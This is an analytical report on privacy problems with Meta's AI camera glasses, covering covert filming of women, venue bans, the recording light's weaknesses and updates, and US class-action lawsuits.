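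A BBC investigation in January 2026 found dozens of male influencers using Ray-Ban Metas to film women secretly, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. One of the women was 21 and on her lunch break. The man followed her into a lift in London and asked for her phone number, according to Mondaq, which publishes articles by law firms. His TikTok video revealed her number and got 1.3 million views, and she received a stream of unwanted calls and messages.

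In another BBC case, a man with smart glasses filmed a woman in a London shopping centre, and the video drew about 40,000 views, according to Digital Trends' *The privacy nightmare of smart glasses turns real*. Techwalla's *Smart Glasses Privacy Concerns* reported that when she contacted him, he offered to remove it for a fee. People who make money from such videos have a reason to keep them up, and charging for removal gave him a second way to profit.

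People at work can't easily walk away from a wearer. ZURB, summarising an article in The Verge, described two customers who repeatedly asked a Target employee for a price check while filming the prank on Ray-Ban Metas. The video got 400,000 views on Instagram. A cashier in Seattle said she saw up to ten wearers an hour and couldn't tell whether a tall man was filming her face or down her shirt.

The problem has also reached schools. The Next Web's *Cinemas, schools and ICE are all banning Meta smart glasses* summarised an investigation by the magazine Futurism, which reviewed large numbers of videos filmed by pupils inside American middle and high schools. Teenage boys shot all of them, and the targets were overwhelmingly girls. Some boys mocked girls' looks or followed girls who had walked away. One pupil filmed himself putting his phone into his school's pouch for confiscated devices while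 his glasses kept recording.

How common any of this is remains unclear. Hong reported that University of Sydney researchers analysed more than 350 pick-up videos and classified the behaviour in 60 percent as potentially harassing. 43 percent of the videos included derogatory commentary about women. The harassment tended to be worse when the camera seemed better hidden. This could mean hidden cameras encourage worse behaviour, or that men who intend to harass women choose hidden cameras. The sample contained only pick-up videos, so it can't show what share of wearers make them.

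Meta told CNN that "small numbers of users" misuse its products. That is probably true, given the millions of pairs it has sold, but a few users can harm many people. One man can film dozens of women, and a video of one woman CNN spoke to had almost 20 million views.

### Meta's removal of harassing videos

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said in answer to a question on his Instagram Stories that Instagram would take down content "taking advantage of people and harassing them", such as many pick-up videos. Bonk (2026) reported his answer on 23 July in *Instagram is now banning users who make creepy content with Meta glasses*. Meta also disabled several accounts, some with very large followings.

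This was more useful than advice to wearers, because many of these men film to get views. Enforcement was patchy, though. Ammon News' *Meta promised to stop creepy AI glasses videos* (2026) says Business Insider still found dozens of pick-up and prank videos on Instagram in mid-August, some from popular or verified creators. By then, Meta had reportedly removed thousands of posts and restricted searches for phrases such as "rizz" (slang for charm) and "cold approach". But TNW reported that Instagram's algorithm kept recommending such videos even though users could no longer search for them. Meta removed most of the school videos only after Futurism pointed them out.

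Mosseri's rule also covers harassment, which is narrower than filming someone without consent. A columnist in the Fort Worth Star-Telegram described a creator who secretly filmed a woman shopping in Dallas, asked her out and kept asking for her number after she declined. The woman objected to the video, but Meta left it up. A moderator who sees only the clip can judge whether the man is rude, but usually can't tell whether the woman knew about the camera. Meta could remove a video whenever the person in it complains, but politicians and abusive officials could then suppress legitimate footage of themselves. Limiting such removals to videos of private individuals approached for entertainment would avoid most of that problem.

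Removal from Instagram doesn't keep a creator off other sites, either. In October, TikTok removed the account of an influencer in Cork, Ireland, who had used smart glasses to film members of the public, including vulnerable people. Campbell (2026) reported in *TikTok removes account of Cork influencer after Instagram ban over harassment* that Instagram had already banned him.

### Owners who changed their habits, and some who didn't

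In early July, Engadget interviewed five people who had been enthusiastic about the glasses. Four owned a pair and the fifth was thinking of buying one.

- Danielle, a travel host in Florida, stopped wearing hers after reading about the contractors who reviewed intimate footage and the men who harassed women. She called the glasses "a fancy paper weight".
- Christian Eisenbarth, a videographer in Los Angeles, liked being able to film from his own viewpoint but had never worn his outside the house, because he feared that people would call him a creep.
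- Martino Wong, a creator and early adopter, still wore his but was more careful in crowds. He sometimes folded them and hung them on his shirt to show that he wasn't using them.
- Jeremy, a photographer, used his as before, mostly for music and family videos, but had turned off cloud uploads.
- Will Kujawa, a video producer, still thought he might buy a pair for work. He planned to carry ordinary prescription glasses as a backup.

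None of them had received an unwanted comment in person. Eisenbarth had never worn his glasses in the street, so he couldn't have been confronted there. Five people are too few to show a general trend, and Engadget was looking for people with something to say about the backlash. But the interviews do show that online hostility alone can keep some people from wearing the glasses.

The December 2025 video of a woman smashing a creator's glasses on the subway suggests that confrontations do happen, but the talk of violence may greatly exaggerate them. In *Did Google Glass Wearers Actually Get Punched in the Face?*, Novak (2026) looked for cases from the Google Glass years and couldn't find anyone who had been properly punched. A few lesser incidents had come to define how people remember that backlash.

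Owners who use the glasses responsibly can fairly complain that the nickname casts suspicion on them. Danielle blamed "a lot of men and their behaviors" for ruining a product she had enjoyed. Kujawa was "blown away" by how mean some people were when he mentioned buying a pair, though he came to understand why they assumed the worst.

Hamish Hector, a reviewer, gave the most detailed positive account in TechRadar's *Meta smart glasses were the best tech I took on my honeymoon*. He and his wife each wore a pair in Tenerife. They listened to podcasts without blocking out their surroundings. The assistant suggested Spanish phrases and, after their luggage leaked, read out Spanish shampoo labels so his wife could avoid certain ingredients. Nobody objected to the glasses. Hector still checked who was in the background of his photos and never used the camera when either of them was in swimwear,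 because he remembered the contractors' accounts. He wanted stricter privacy rules but not a ban. Reading the labels required the camera, but most of what the couple valued, such as the music and the spoken phrases, didn't.

### Places that banned the glasses

The table draws mainly on TNW, along with Kuo's *UK Pubs, Theatres, and Comic-Con Are Writing Meta's Glasses Out* (2026), Android Central's *You can no longer wear Xreal or Meta's smart glasses in public* and 6abc's *Philadelphia Courts implement ban on smart/META AI eyeglasses* (2026). The New York entry comes from the court system's memorandum, *Prohibition Against Smart Glasses in Court Facilities* (Barry, 2026).

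| Institution | Rule | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| MSC Cruises | No smart glasses in public areas of its ships; crew may confiscate them | Secret recording of guests |
| College Board, which runs the SAT, an American university entrance test | No smart glasses during the test | Cheating |
| Philadelphia courts | Ban from 30 March 2026; offenders risk arrest | Privacy, and illegal recording of proceedings |
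| New York State courts | Ban from 20 July 2026; visitors leave the glasses with security staff | Secret recording of proceedings |
| Monopoly Events, which runs British Comic-Cons | Ban in July 2026 | Covert recording of visitors and celebrity guests |
| DEF CON, an American hacker conference | Ban at its August 2026 event | Photography without consent |
| Wetherspoons pubs and Soho House clubs | The glasses break existing rules against filming | Privacy of customers or members |
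| US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) | Staff may not wear them at work | Leaks of sensitive information |
| School districts in Florida, California and Nevada | Explicit bans | Pupils filming other pupils |
| Many British cinemas | Restrictions on wearing them | Film piracy and customers' privacy |

Some of these rules are older than the summer. MSC's ban dates from December, according to Android Central's *Everyone hates glassholes*, and Philadelphia's courts acted three months before the launch. An ICE spokesperson said "nothing has changed", because the agency had always prohibited personal body-worn cameras. The British cinemas' trade body had advised its members to keep recording wearables out of auditoriums since 2014, when the worry was Google Glass. In August it knew of no outright bans by its members, so reports that cinema chains had banned the glasses were overstated.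 The new question for many institutions was whether their old rules against filming covered ordinary-looking glasses.

These rules are hard to enforce. Han (2026) reported in November, in *From metal detectors to eyeglass checks, US exams confront AI cheating*, that the College Board doesn't require every test centre to inspect candidates' glasses. Gizmodo pointed out that some of the glasses best suited to cheating have no camera or speakers, which makes them even harder to spot. Courts can enforce the rules more easily because they already have security staff at the door.

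New York's ban covers smart glasses with prescription lenses, and its signs advise visitors to bring ordinary glasses as well. DEF CON also made no exception for prescription lenses, according to Slashdot's *DEF CON Bans Meta-Style 'Pervert Glasses'*. A second pair is enough for a short-sighted lawyer, but it doesn't help a blind witness who uses the camera to find the right courtroom. The New York memorandum applies to everyone who enters and mentions no exception for disabled people. Meta told reporters that limiting the use of the technology "would be a major step backwards", but a court or theatre could allow the glasses as a disability aid and still refuse them to other visitors.

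Burning Man, the arts festival in Nevada, required people to get explicit consent before recording anyone, according to OECD's *Burning Man 2026 Enacts Consent Rules Amid AI Glasses Privacy Concerns* (2026). The rule restricts recording rather than the glasses, so people can still use the glasses' other useful functions, but people can enforce it only if they notice the recording.

### "Social learning" and the comparison with phones

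Meta's Andrew Bosworth was more optimistic about these conflicts. Around the launch he reminded reporters that camera phones had once been controversial too, and said that "there is this social learning thing that has to happen". He meant that people would work out manners for the glasses as they became familiar, and that Meta would try to be open about what the glasses could do. Gizmodo's *Meta Thinks ‘Social Learning’ Can Fix Smart Glasses’ Privacy Problems* agreed that no company can decree social norms, but read the phrase as Meta's way of saying "it's on you", because the new line came with no camera cover and no announced change to how Meta handled users' data.

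Meta's press office has made the comparison with phones more bluntly. When 404 Media asked about men who had used the glasses to film massage-parlour workers while asking them for sex, a spokesperson wondered whether it "would have been a story had they used the new iPhone". The comparison has some merit, because a phone can film secretly from a shirt pocket or a table and, unlike the glasses, has no light on the front to warn people. Meta's terms also forbid using the glasses for harassment, and a user who breaks them is responsible for his actions.

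404 Media's *What’s the Difference Between AI Glasses and an iPhone?* replied that the glasses exist partly so that wearers can record without giving themselves away by holding up a phone. In Meta's promotional video for its display glasses, Mark Zuckerberg talked about sharing something "without taking out your phone". In dozens of videos 404 Media watched, people rarely remarked on the recording, which suggests that most hadn't noticed the light or didn't know what it meant. A man with a phone hidden in his pocket also gets a poor picture, whereas with the glasses he can look a woman in the eye, chat with her and get a clear video of her face.

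On covert filming, the critics have the better argument. Familiarity will help somewhat, because more people will learn to recognise the glasses and the light. Bosworth probably didn't have the nickname and the venue bans in mind, but they are also a kind of social learning. But people could develop manners for camera phones partly because they could usually see when someone was filming and object. Some bystanders now use Nearby Glasses, a free app that warns them when Meta's glasses are close. Hong reported that it had more than 100,000 downloads on Google Play by mid-August. Its developer, Yves Jeanrenaud, called it an imperfect approach. The alert doesn't show whether the camera is on, so bystanders still have to look for the light.

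## The recording light and Meta's changes to it

A white LED about 2 millimetres wide signals to bystanders that someone's Meta glasses are filming. Meta enlarged it from 0.9 millimetres in 2023, according to the company's *Bystander Privacy* (2025), a short paper about when the light comes on.

The recording light can fail to warn people nearby if the owner has disabled it, if they don't see it, or if they don't know what it means. Meta released two software updates in the summer of 2026 to stop owners from disabling the light. Software can do much less to make the light easier to see in sunshine or to help strangers understand it.

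### Photos and videos

The light blinks briefly for a photo and throughout a video, and the wearer can't switch it off. Meta (2026) explained the design in an FAQ published on 7 July, two weeks after it launched its own-brand glasses. It said it had looked at many options and found that white light offered "the best combination of visibility and experience". It also said it had tested how bright the light had to be in daytime and how often it should blink during a video, but it gave no results.

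The glasses make a shutter noise that only the wearer hears, and Meta rejected making it audible at a distance as "simply not practical". That is partly convincing, because a click loud enough to hear in a busy bar would be too loud at a wedding. But a sound would alert blind people and anyone looking away from the light.

### Questions to the assistant

Meta's promise about the light covers only content captured "for your gallery". When the wearer asks Meta AI about something in view, the light stays off on most models. Meta disclosed this in its 2025 paper. Hamburg's data protection authority, which handles Meta's cases in Germany, confirmed it by testing two generations of Ray-Bans. The table combines Meta's description with the test results in PPC Land (2026).

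| What the wearer does | 2023 Ray-Ban Meta | 2025 Ray-Ban Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Takes a photo | Bright flash of about a second | Brief blink |
| Records a video | Light alternates between dim and bright | Light alternates between off and bright |
| Asks the assistant about the surroundings | Light glows dimly | Light stays off |

Meta attributes the 2023 model's exception to its "device architecture". Hamburg didn't test Meta's own-brand glasses from June 2026, but their light almost certainly stays off too, because they share a hardware platform with the 2025 Ray-Bans and Meta's paper lists no other exception.

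Live AI seems to follow a different rule. UploadVR's *Meta Is Improving Its Smart Glasses Privacy LED Tampering Detection* and Sunglass Hut's staff document both say the light is active during a session. Meta's paper, which is about a year older than UploadVR's article, makes no exception for live AI. Meta may have changed the rule since then, or may have had only short questions in mind.

Meta's main argument for leaving the light off is that people stop noticing a signal they see all the time. If the light blinked whenever someone asked about a menu or a parking sign, bystanders might ignore it when somebody was filming them. Meta also thinks bystanders care more about pictures the wearer might share than about pictures that only help answer a question. Meta's *Privacy, built in every pair* promises that software automatically blurs faces and number plates in pictures used to answer questions,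 and that these pictures don't go into the gallery.

The worry about people tuning out is reasonable, but Meta could give the assistant a different signal, such as a steady, dimmer light. The 2023 glasses already do something close to that, though only because of how Meta built them. Even when a picture is kept out of the gallery, the wearer can review it under "Chats" in the app, along with the request and the answer, according to a Meta help page. A wearer can therefore end up with a picture of a stranger on their phone even though the light never came on. The blurring should hide the face, though workers in Nairobi said it sometimes failed in footage they reviewed.

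Meta has described the light less carefully elsewhere. Knake (2026), in *Meta's AI Modes Record Without the LED. Should Germany's Regulator Reconsider?*, noted that Meta presents the light on a product page as a signal that the camera is active. Most people would assume that the camera is off when the light is off. Germany's network agency, which had relied on the light when it declined to ban the glasses, told Knake it couldn't yet share an assessment of the AI functions.

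The change also raises a security concern. Privacy Guides' *The Next Version of Meta's AI Glasses Will Activate the Camera* (2026) pointed out that many laptops are wired so that the camera can't run without its indicator light. Meta said it had hard-wired the light on Ray-Ban Stories, but its newer glasses can evidently use the camera with the light off. An attacker who controlled the software might be able to do the same. Privacy Guides gave no example of such an attack, so this is only a plausible weakness for now.

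### The July update for damaged lights

Some owners disabled the light to film people secretly, and others sold this as a service. UploadVR credits the technology journalist Joanna Stern with exposing the trade in June 2026. Some customers made social media videos or had sexual motives, and a few wanted to film the police covertly.

From the 2023 Ray-Bans onwards, the glasses had blocked the camera from starting if they detected something covering the light. Ray-Ban Stories have no such check. Meta calls the 2023 model its second generation because it counts Stories as the first, and this has caused some confusion. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses* that the July update was for "the second-generation smart glasses", which many readers would take to mean only the 2025 Ray-Bans.

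Meta's update turns the camera off if the glasses detect that someone has damaged or tampered with the recording light. Meta released it for all its Ray-Ban and Oakley models and for its new own-brand line, according to Road to VR's *Meta Closes Smart Glasses Privacy Loophole With New Camera-Killing Update*. Owners can't refuse the update, and it also applies to glasses that were altered before it came out. Once the camera is off, the glasses apparently still work for music and calls.

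Meta also said it removes advertisements for tampering services from its platforms, may ban the accounts behind them, and takes legal action against sellers. UploadVR wrote that the legal grounds for such action were unclear.

Meta's Alex Himel told The Verge that the company knew misuse was increasing as more people bought the glasses. He said Meta had planned to release the update after launching the cheaper line. Releasing the update first would have been better for bystanders, but the delay was only about two weeks.

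### The August update for covered lights

In its July answers, Meta also said that the camera is disabled when people try to cover the light. That wasn't quite true. Android Authority's *Meta fixes distressingly obvious smart glasses recording LED loophole* (2026) explained that the glasses checked the light only when a recording began, so covering it later didn't stop the recording. Hamburg's testers found the same gap.

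Meta began closing the loophole seven weeks later. Bell (2026), in *Meta is closing a loophole that allowed people to record*, reported the update on 27 August. The camera now stops recording if the wearer covers the light, and PhoneArena, citing Himel, reported that it stops instantly. Reports describe the change as applying to Meta's AI glasses in general. Meta hasn't said whether it works identically on the Ray-Ban, Oakley and own-brand models, or how often the glasses check the light. A longer interval between checks would let a wearer film more before the camera stops.

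TechRadar's *'Not easily visible… particularly outdoors and in direct sunlight'*, published on 23 September, reports that an independent test confirmed the glasses can no longer record with the light covered at any point. This is good evidence that the August update works. However, the test was about covered lights, so the evidence that the July update detects damaged ones still comes mainly from Meta.

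Hamburg's testers had also found some coverings that the glasses never detected. The August update changed when the glasses check the light, but it's unclear whether it also made them better at recognising those coverings. Hamburg did much of its testing between autumn 2025 and spring 2026, before either update.

The Dutch data protection authority tested six pairs of AI camera glasses in September and October, after both updates. Five kept recording with the light covered, although the manufacturers had said this should be impossible. But the authority didn't name the brands, according to *The Dutch data protection authority's tests of six AI camera glasses* (2026). Meta's glasses may have been the pair that stopped, one of the five that didn't, or not in the sample. The result reflects badly on AI camera glasses in general but doesn't show whether Meta's update works.

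### A light that people don't see

Hamburg published its 53-page report on 10 September. Its testers found the light essentially invisible outdoors or in direct sunlight, PPC Land reported. It worked only for people who stood close to the wearer and looked directly at the frame. The testers found the 2025 Ray-Bans somewhat easier to notice during a video because their light goes fully off between flashes.

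Meta advertises "a light you can't miss", but neither Meta nor Hamburg's data protection authority has supplied the details needed to check its claim about the light. Nicolaus (2026), in *Datenschutzbehörde sieht bei Meta Smart Glasses Risiko für heimliche Aufnahmen*, noted that it is unclear from what distances and angles the authority judged it. This is a serious omission, because most people in a conversation would still notice a light that disappears at ten metres, but hardly anybody would notice one that disappears at two. Meta has been just as vague about its own tests.

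The other evidence is mostly consistent with Hamburg's findings. The Dutch authority found that only one of its six pairs had a light that was noticeable from some distance in everyday conditions. Most of the others used a white light, and some were too dim or didn't blink. *Wearable AR in Everyday Contexts* (2025), an analysis of YouTube videos about wearable devices, found that Ray-Ban users considered the light hard to notice by day and easier to see at night. One user liked "how sneaky" the glasses are because their fiancée, who disliked phone pictures, didn't notice them.

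A regulator that tested the glasses and YouTube users who enjoy them both found the light difficult to see in daylight, so Meta's slogan is hard to believe for outdoor use. The YouTube users aren't typical owners, and their comments can't show how often bystanders miss the light. The camera's wide angle probably makes the light easier to miss, because a person at the edge of the picture sees the glasses from the side, where Hamburg found the light least useful.

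Some people would miss even a brighter light because they are busy or looking elsewhere. *Rethinking Privacy Indicators in Extended Reality* (2025) calls them "situationally impaired" and explores signals that use more than one sense. It also cites earlier research that found ordinary status lights too subtle to show that a device is recording. Meta objects to a loud sound, but a light alone can't warn these people.

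### A light that people don't understand

HateAid, a German human rights organisation, found in a study that 61 percent of adults did not correctly recognise the light as a recording signal and 65 percent could not confidently tell smart glasses from ordinary ones, according to Soares (2026) in *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage*.

Soares gives neither the sample nor the method, and both could change the figures considerably. For example, people find it easier to choose an answer from a list than to explain an unfamiliar light, and easier to judge the light in a close-up picture than on a passer-by. HateAid also had a position to defend, as it had filed a criminal complaint over the sale of the glasses in August. The 61 percent suggests that misunderstanding is common, but it can't be added to Hamburg's findings to estimate how many people receive a warning, because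 the two measure different things.

An American survey by Security.org supports the same conclusion. Only 20 percent of adults were very confident that they could recognise glasses with a camera, and 72 percent worried about being secretly recorded in public with a wearable device, as ConsumerAffairs (2026) reported. The survey did not test recognition, and people may be better or worse at spotting the glasses than they think. Some respondents may also have had another device in mind. *2026 Smart Glasses Market Report and Adoption Statistics* (2026), which presents the survey, estimates that 13.4 million Americans own camera glasses, but EssilorLuxottica's published figures for 2023 to 2025 add up to only about 9 million pairs worldwide. Other brands and sales in 2026 explain part of the difference.

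The light's colour may be part of the problem. Meta argued that a light is familiar from laptops and older video cameras, but *Wearable AR in Everyday Contexts* found that many bystanders didn't know what the light was for because it lacked the blinking red they associate with recording. White light on glasses can also look like a reflection. Red would probably mean more to people who notice it, but it might be harder to notice in daylight.

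Outlook Business reported that Meta launched a campaign alongside the August update to teach the public what the light means. More people will probably recognise the signal as a result, which no software change could achieve. But people who learn that a blinking light means recording will naturally assume that the camera is not in use when there is no light. Unless Meta also explains the exception for the assistant, the campaign could make them more confident in that mistaken assumption.

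### What bystanders want

In a German survey published in August by the digital industry association Bitkom, eight in ten people wanted smart glasses to show clearly when they are recording, and 76 percent did not want others to record them with such glasses. Yet 43 percent would wear a pair themselves, according to Bitkom's *An Smart Glasses scheiden sich die Geister* (2026). The last two figures total 119 percent, so at least 19 percent must hold both views if everybody answered both questions. Someone may want the glasses for music or translation and still dislike being filmed.

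The light gives people notice of a recording but no control over it. Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the Austrian privacy group noyb, told Soares that people who discover a recording still have to walk up to the wearer and ask for its deletion. That takes some courage, especially for a woman approaching a man who has just followed her to film her. *Mind the Gap* (2026) used a questionnaire to ask bystanders whether they should have the right to decide if smart glasses photograph them, and wearers whether they should get consent before recording. It also asked both groups whether an LED was adequate. The answers show what people think is right, which may differ from what wearers do in practice.

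Researchers have built several alternatives that rely less on a stranger noticing a light. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a review published in November, describes one that uses vibrations from the wearer's own speech to control power to the microphone. An indicator shows others when the microphone has power. Its developers tested it on 12 people and showed videos of it to 150 others to see whether they would accept it. It reduces recording while the wearer is silent, but the microphone can still pick up a bystander who talks while the wearer is speaking. The 150 people also judged it from videos, and a device in a video is easier to accept than one worn by a stranger nearby.

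The same review covers BystandARIA, which gives the light to the bystander instead of the wearer. The bystander's LED flickers in a coded pattern, and a computer connected to the glasses' camera reads the code and changes whether it blurs that person's face. In controlled tests, it detected the signals with 85 percent accuracy and took 50 milliseconds per frame, which is fast enough for about 20 frames a second. But an error rate of 15 percent is high for something meant to protect people, and lighting, distance and movement also affected its performance. The bigger objection is that people who never bought the glasses would have to carry a gadget to avoid being filmed.

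*Now You See Me, Now You Don't* (2026) describes a fairer default. Its prototype, SITARA, blurs people as the camera captures them, so they don't have to notice anything to be protected. It can replace the blur with an artificial face to make the picture look more natural. The software encrypts the real image and unlocks it only if the person consents. SITARA runs on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, which suggests the method doesn't need a large server. It would still have to run on the battery of a 54-gram pair of glasses and find faces reliably in a crowd. It would also make ordinary family videos more of a nuisance, unless relatives could consent once for all future videos.

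For one study in the November review, researchers had owners keep a diary for two weeks and then interviewed them about when they recorded and how they let others know. According to the review, the glasses' discreet design can make it harder to be open about recording. Since the study relied on what wearers reported, it couldn't measure how many bystanders noticed. An experiment in ordinary streets and rooms, with known distances and unsuspecting passers-by, would be more useful than another opinion survey, though researchers would have to address the problem of filming people without their consent.

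### The "super-sensing" prototype

On 9 July, two days after Meta published its answers about the light, the Financial Times reported that the company was testing prototype "super-sensing" glasses. According to MacRumors' *Meta's 'Super Sensing' Prototype Glasses Quietly Record Everything* (2026), the glasses collect sound continuously and take a photo every few seconds, so the wearer can later ask the assistant about things they saw or heard, or get help recalling their day.

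Executives were planning to leave the LED off while these features ran. In a passage quoted by Privacy Guides, several of the newspaper's sources said this could still change. Privacy Guides' headline overstates the plan by treating the feature as certain for the next version of the glasses, since Meta has announced no such product.

Under the reported plan, Meta would not store the raw pictures and sound, and the wearer couldn't open them. The glasses might instead upload metadata, or information that software extracts from the recordings, according to Biometric Update's *AI glasses reveal widening gap between Meta's privacy safeguards and AI ambitions*.

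Meta spokesperson Dina El-Kassaby told Fortune that the company doesn't comment on internal prototypes, and did not deny the report or promise that the light would stay on. El-Kassaby pointed to Aria, Meta's research glasses, as a way to help people "without capturing photos and videos the way traditional cameras work", and said the company was "committed to getting our glasses right".

Mark McCreary, a lawyer at the firm Fox Rothschild, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the July safeguard was a positive step, but that a cynic might see it as a distraction from the prototype. The dates fit that interpretation and Himel's explanation, that Meta had planned the update to follow the June launch, equally well.

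Someone who films deliberately chooses a subject and a moment, and a person who notices can object to that particular recording. Super-sensing glasses would record without the wearer making that choice. If they took a photo every five seconds, they would produce 5,760 pictures in eight hours, and the wearer would not know who was in most of them. The rule against filming a stranger in a lift is easy to understand, but it is much less obvious what a considerate wearer should do with glasses that record every lift, office and dinner table by default.

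This could be very valuable to someone with a failing memory, or to a blind person looking for their keys. Discarding the raw recordings would also prevent much of the harm behind the "pervert glasses" nickname, because the wearer would have no video to post. But the extracted information could still include who was in the room, what they said and how they seemed to know each other. A searchable record of a friend's remarks over several months may be more intrusive than one embarrassing clip, even if it includes no pictures of the friend.

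By Meta's own reasoning, the LED can't solve this, because people would learn to ignore it if it blinked all day and would have no warning if it stayed off. Bystanders would have to depend on limits inside the product, such as what the software may extract about them and how soon it deletes the results. Meta advises wearers to stop recording when somebody objects, but bystanders can't object to a recording they don't know about.

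## American lawsuits and lawmakers

By early December 2026, no American court was reported to have ruled on whether Meta had broken the law with its glasses. The plaintiffs' claims therefore remain allegations, even where newspaper investigations or Meta's own notices support parts of them.

The suits are proposed class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. A judge has to approve the class before those few people can represent it.

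| Case | Court | Who is suing | Main claims | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartone v. Meta and Luxottica | Federal court, Northern District of California | Buyers and, since 31 August, bystanders | Misleading advertising; use of recordings without consent | Bystander class proposed; suit consolidated by October |
| Complaint by more than 70 people | Probably the same case as Bartone | Owners, and possibly people they recorded | Wiretapping, product defect | Reported from 18 September |
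| Alvarez and Wahl v. Meta | Not named in press coverage | Two parents and their children | Biometric privacy | Reported in early September |
| Suit over unrequested recordings | Federal court in California | One owner | Recording without the wake words | Filed in autumn 2026 |

### The buyers' case

Gina Bartone of New Jersey and Mateo Canu of Los Angeles sued Meta and Luxottica of America, EssilorLuxottica's American subsidiary, on 4 March 2026, five days after the Swedish newspapers published their report on the workers in Nairobi. Both say they bought Ray-Ban Metas because they trusted Meta's privacy assurances, according to *Designed for Privacy?*, a legal analysis of the case from MediaLaws. The analysis describes the glasses as silently streaming the wearer's most intimate moments to reviewers overseas. This overstates the published evidence, which concerns clips that reached Meta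 through the assistant. Nobody has shown a constant stream.

Truth in Advertising's *Meta AI “Smart” Glasses* lists seven similar suits filed in the same court that month, two of which also name the contractor Sama as a defendant. Peter Canady sued on 11 March, alleging that Meta and Luxottica broke federal and state wiretapping laws by secretly passing customers' videos to contractors, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta, Luxottica Again Sued Over AI Smart Glasses Video Sharing* (2026). Another owner, Tim Burman, apparently sued in a California state court. *Tim Burman vs Meta Platforms* (2026) adds claims under laws against unauthorised access to computers and stored messages, and also covers the privacy of wearers' children.

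The Bartone case grew quickly. The *Bartone v Meta and Luxottica first amended complaint* (2026), filed on 26 March, has 19 named plaintiffs and runs to 180 pages. The judge is Edward Chen.

The advertising claim is probably the easiest for buyers to prove. Meta promoted the glasses as "designed for privacy, controlled by you". Under California law, the plaintiffs must show that the slogan would probably mislead an ordinary shopper and that they lost money as a result, for example by paying more than they would have if they had known about the reviewers. They don't have to prove that a worker in Nairobi watched their own videos, which would be very hard without Meta's records. Meta can answer that "designed for privacy" is too vague to be false, since courts usually tolerate general praise in advertising. "Controlled by you" is more specific and harder to defend, because at the time anyone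 who used the camera with the assistant had to let Meta keep the pictures.

Wiretapping law is harder to apply. Federal law forbids deliberately intercepting the contents of a communication, such as a private conversation, but generally allows it if one of the people talking agrees. California requires everyone's agreement to record a confidential conversation. A wearer who asks Meta AI a question is talking to Meta's own service, so Meta could argue that it received the question rather than intercepting it. That argument is weaker if the recording began by accident or picked up a conversation in the background.

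Meta's main defence so far is that it disclosed the contractors' review. In March a spokesperson told Fortune that Meta's privacy policy covers the review, and that Meta first filters the data "to protect people's privacy". The wording of such policies can decide a case. Law360's *Meta 'Voiceprint' Privacy Suit Turns On Use Terms, Judge Says* reports that a California federal judge said Meta's privacy and use terms would be "controlling" in a separate suit over whether it unlawfully captured Facebook users' "voiceprints". But a close reading of the terms could also help the glasses' owners, because Meta's policy told them little about people watching their footage.

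Meta has since dropped Sama and, in September, began letting wearers stop it from storing pictures taken for the assistant. Neither change cancels claims about earlier footage. The plaintiffs can't easily use the changes against Meta, because a federal evidence rule generally bars using later fixes as proof of fault. The rule exists so that companies aren't afraid to improve their products while being sued.

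### The bystanders' claim

On 31 August the plaintiffs amended their complaint to include people who had never bought or worn the glasses but whom wearers had recorded without their knowledge. Their central argument, quoted in Hong (2026), *‘Feeding the beast’*, is that even a bystander who notices the glasses and agrees to a recording "cannot have consented to the mass amalgamation of their data", because Meta and Luxottica made no effort to tell bystanders what happens when the glasses are in AI mode.

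A buyer accepts Meta's terms while setting up the glasses, so Meta can argue that the buyer agreed to its policy. The buyer's best reply is that Meta hid the important part or contradicted it in its advertising. A bystander doesn't need that reply, because they never accepted the terms. Someone cooking dinner while a guest wearing the glasses asks Meta AI about the saucepan may not know that the glasses have a camera.

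Agreeing to be filmed also doesn't mean agreeing to everything Meta might do with the footage. The cook may be happy for a friend to have a picture of dinner, but not for a contractor to label it or an AI model to be trained on it. This seems to me the plaintiffs' best point, and making the recording light brighter wouldn't resolve it.

Bystanders lose something by not being customers, though. They paid nothing and didn't rely on Meta's advertising, so the slogan is of little use to them. They have to rely mostly on wiretapping and general privacy law, where several facts could work against them:

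- A silent picture of a passer-by contains no conversation to intercept.
- Someone talking loudly in a café can't expect much privacy there, whereas someone at home can.
- If a bystander is talking to the wearer, the wearer's agreement may be enough under federal law, though not under California's rule for confidential conversations.
- The wearer decided where to point the camera, and Meta could argue that the wearer is responsible.

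Meta's reply to the last point would be stronger if the glasses only saved pictures to the wearer's phone. But the plaintiffs object to what Meta did with recordings after they reached its servers, and no wearer chose that treatment for the bystander.

The class also poses a practical problem. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Hit With Sweeping New Claims*, reported that the plaintiffs put the number of affected bystanders in the "millions". Most of them do not know they are in Meta's data. Identifying them by name might require matching their faces against other photographs, which privacy groups do not want Meta to do. A judge could define the class without naming each member, but would still have to decide whether a person filmed in a bathroom and a person filmed crossing a street have enough in common to share one case.

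Ryan Clarkson, co-lead counsel for the plaintiffs, told Hong that technology companies want ever more recordings to improve their AI, which he called "feeding the beast". Meta's spokesperson replied, "We disagree with these allegations and will fight them." Lawyers at Barnes & Thornburg pointed out that the harm can affect partners and other household members as well as strangers, and asked whose privacy Meta had promised to protect. The "you" in the slogan "controlled by you" can only be the wearer, so the slogan doesn't settle that question.

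### The complaint by more than 70 people

In mid-September the Los Angeles Times reported that more than 70 people were suing Meta because workers had seen intimate images from the glasses. MediaPost's *Lawsuits Mount Over Meta's Smart Glasses* (2026) describes them all as users. The News International's *Meta faces lawsuit over Ray-Ban glasses and privacy concerns* (2026) describes people who both bought the glasses and appeared in the recordings. Yildirim's *Senators Launch Inquiry Into Meta's 'Pervert Glasses'* (2026) reports that many said they hadn't known their glasses had captured those moments.

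This is probably the amended Bartone case, described differently. Law360's *Meta AI Glasses Privacy Suit Expands To Add Bystander Class* had already described "dozens of consumers" suing together in that case, which began with two plaintiffs and had 19 by the end of March. Law360's October article *Meta Smart Glasses Suit Will Test Privacy Law For Bystanders* also refers to a single consolidated suit with a recently proposed bystander class.

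Several reports called the September complaint new, which is weak evidence that it is a separate case. Hong's article also calls the August amendment a new lawsuit, then explains that it grew out of the March one. Until someone checks the case numbers, it is safer not to add the 70 plaintiffs to the Bartone total.

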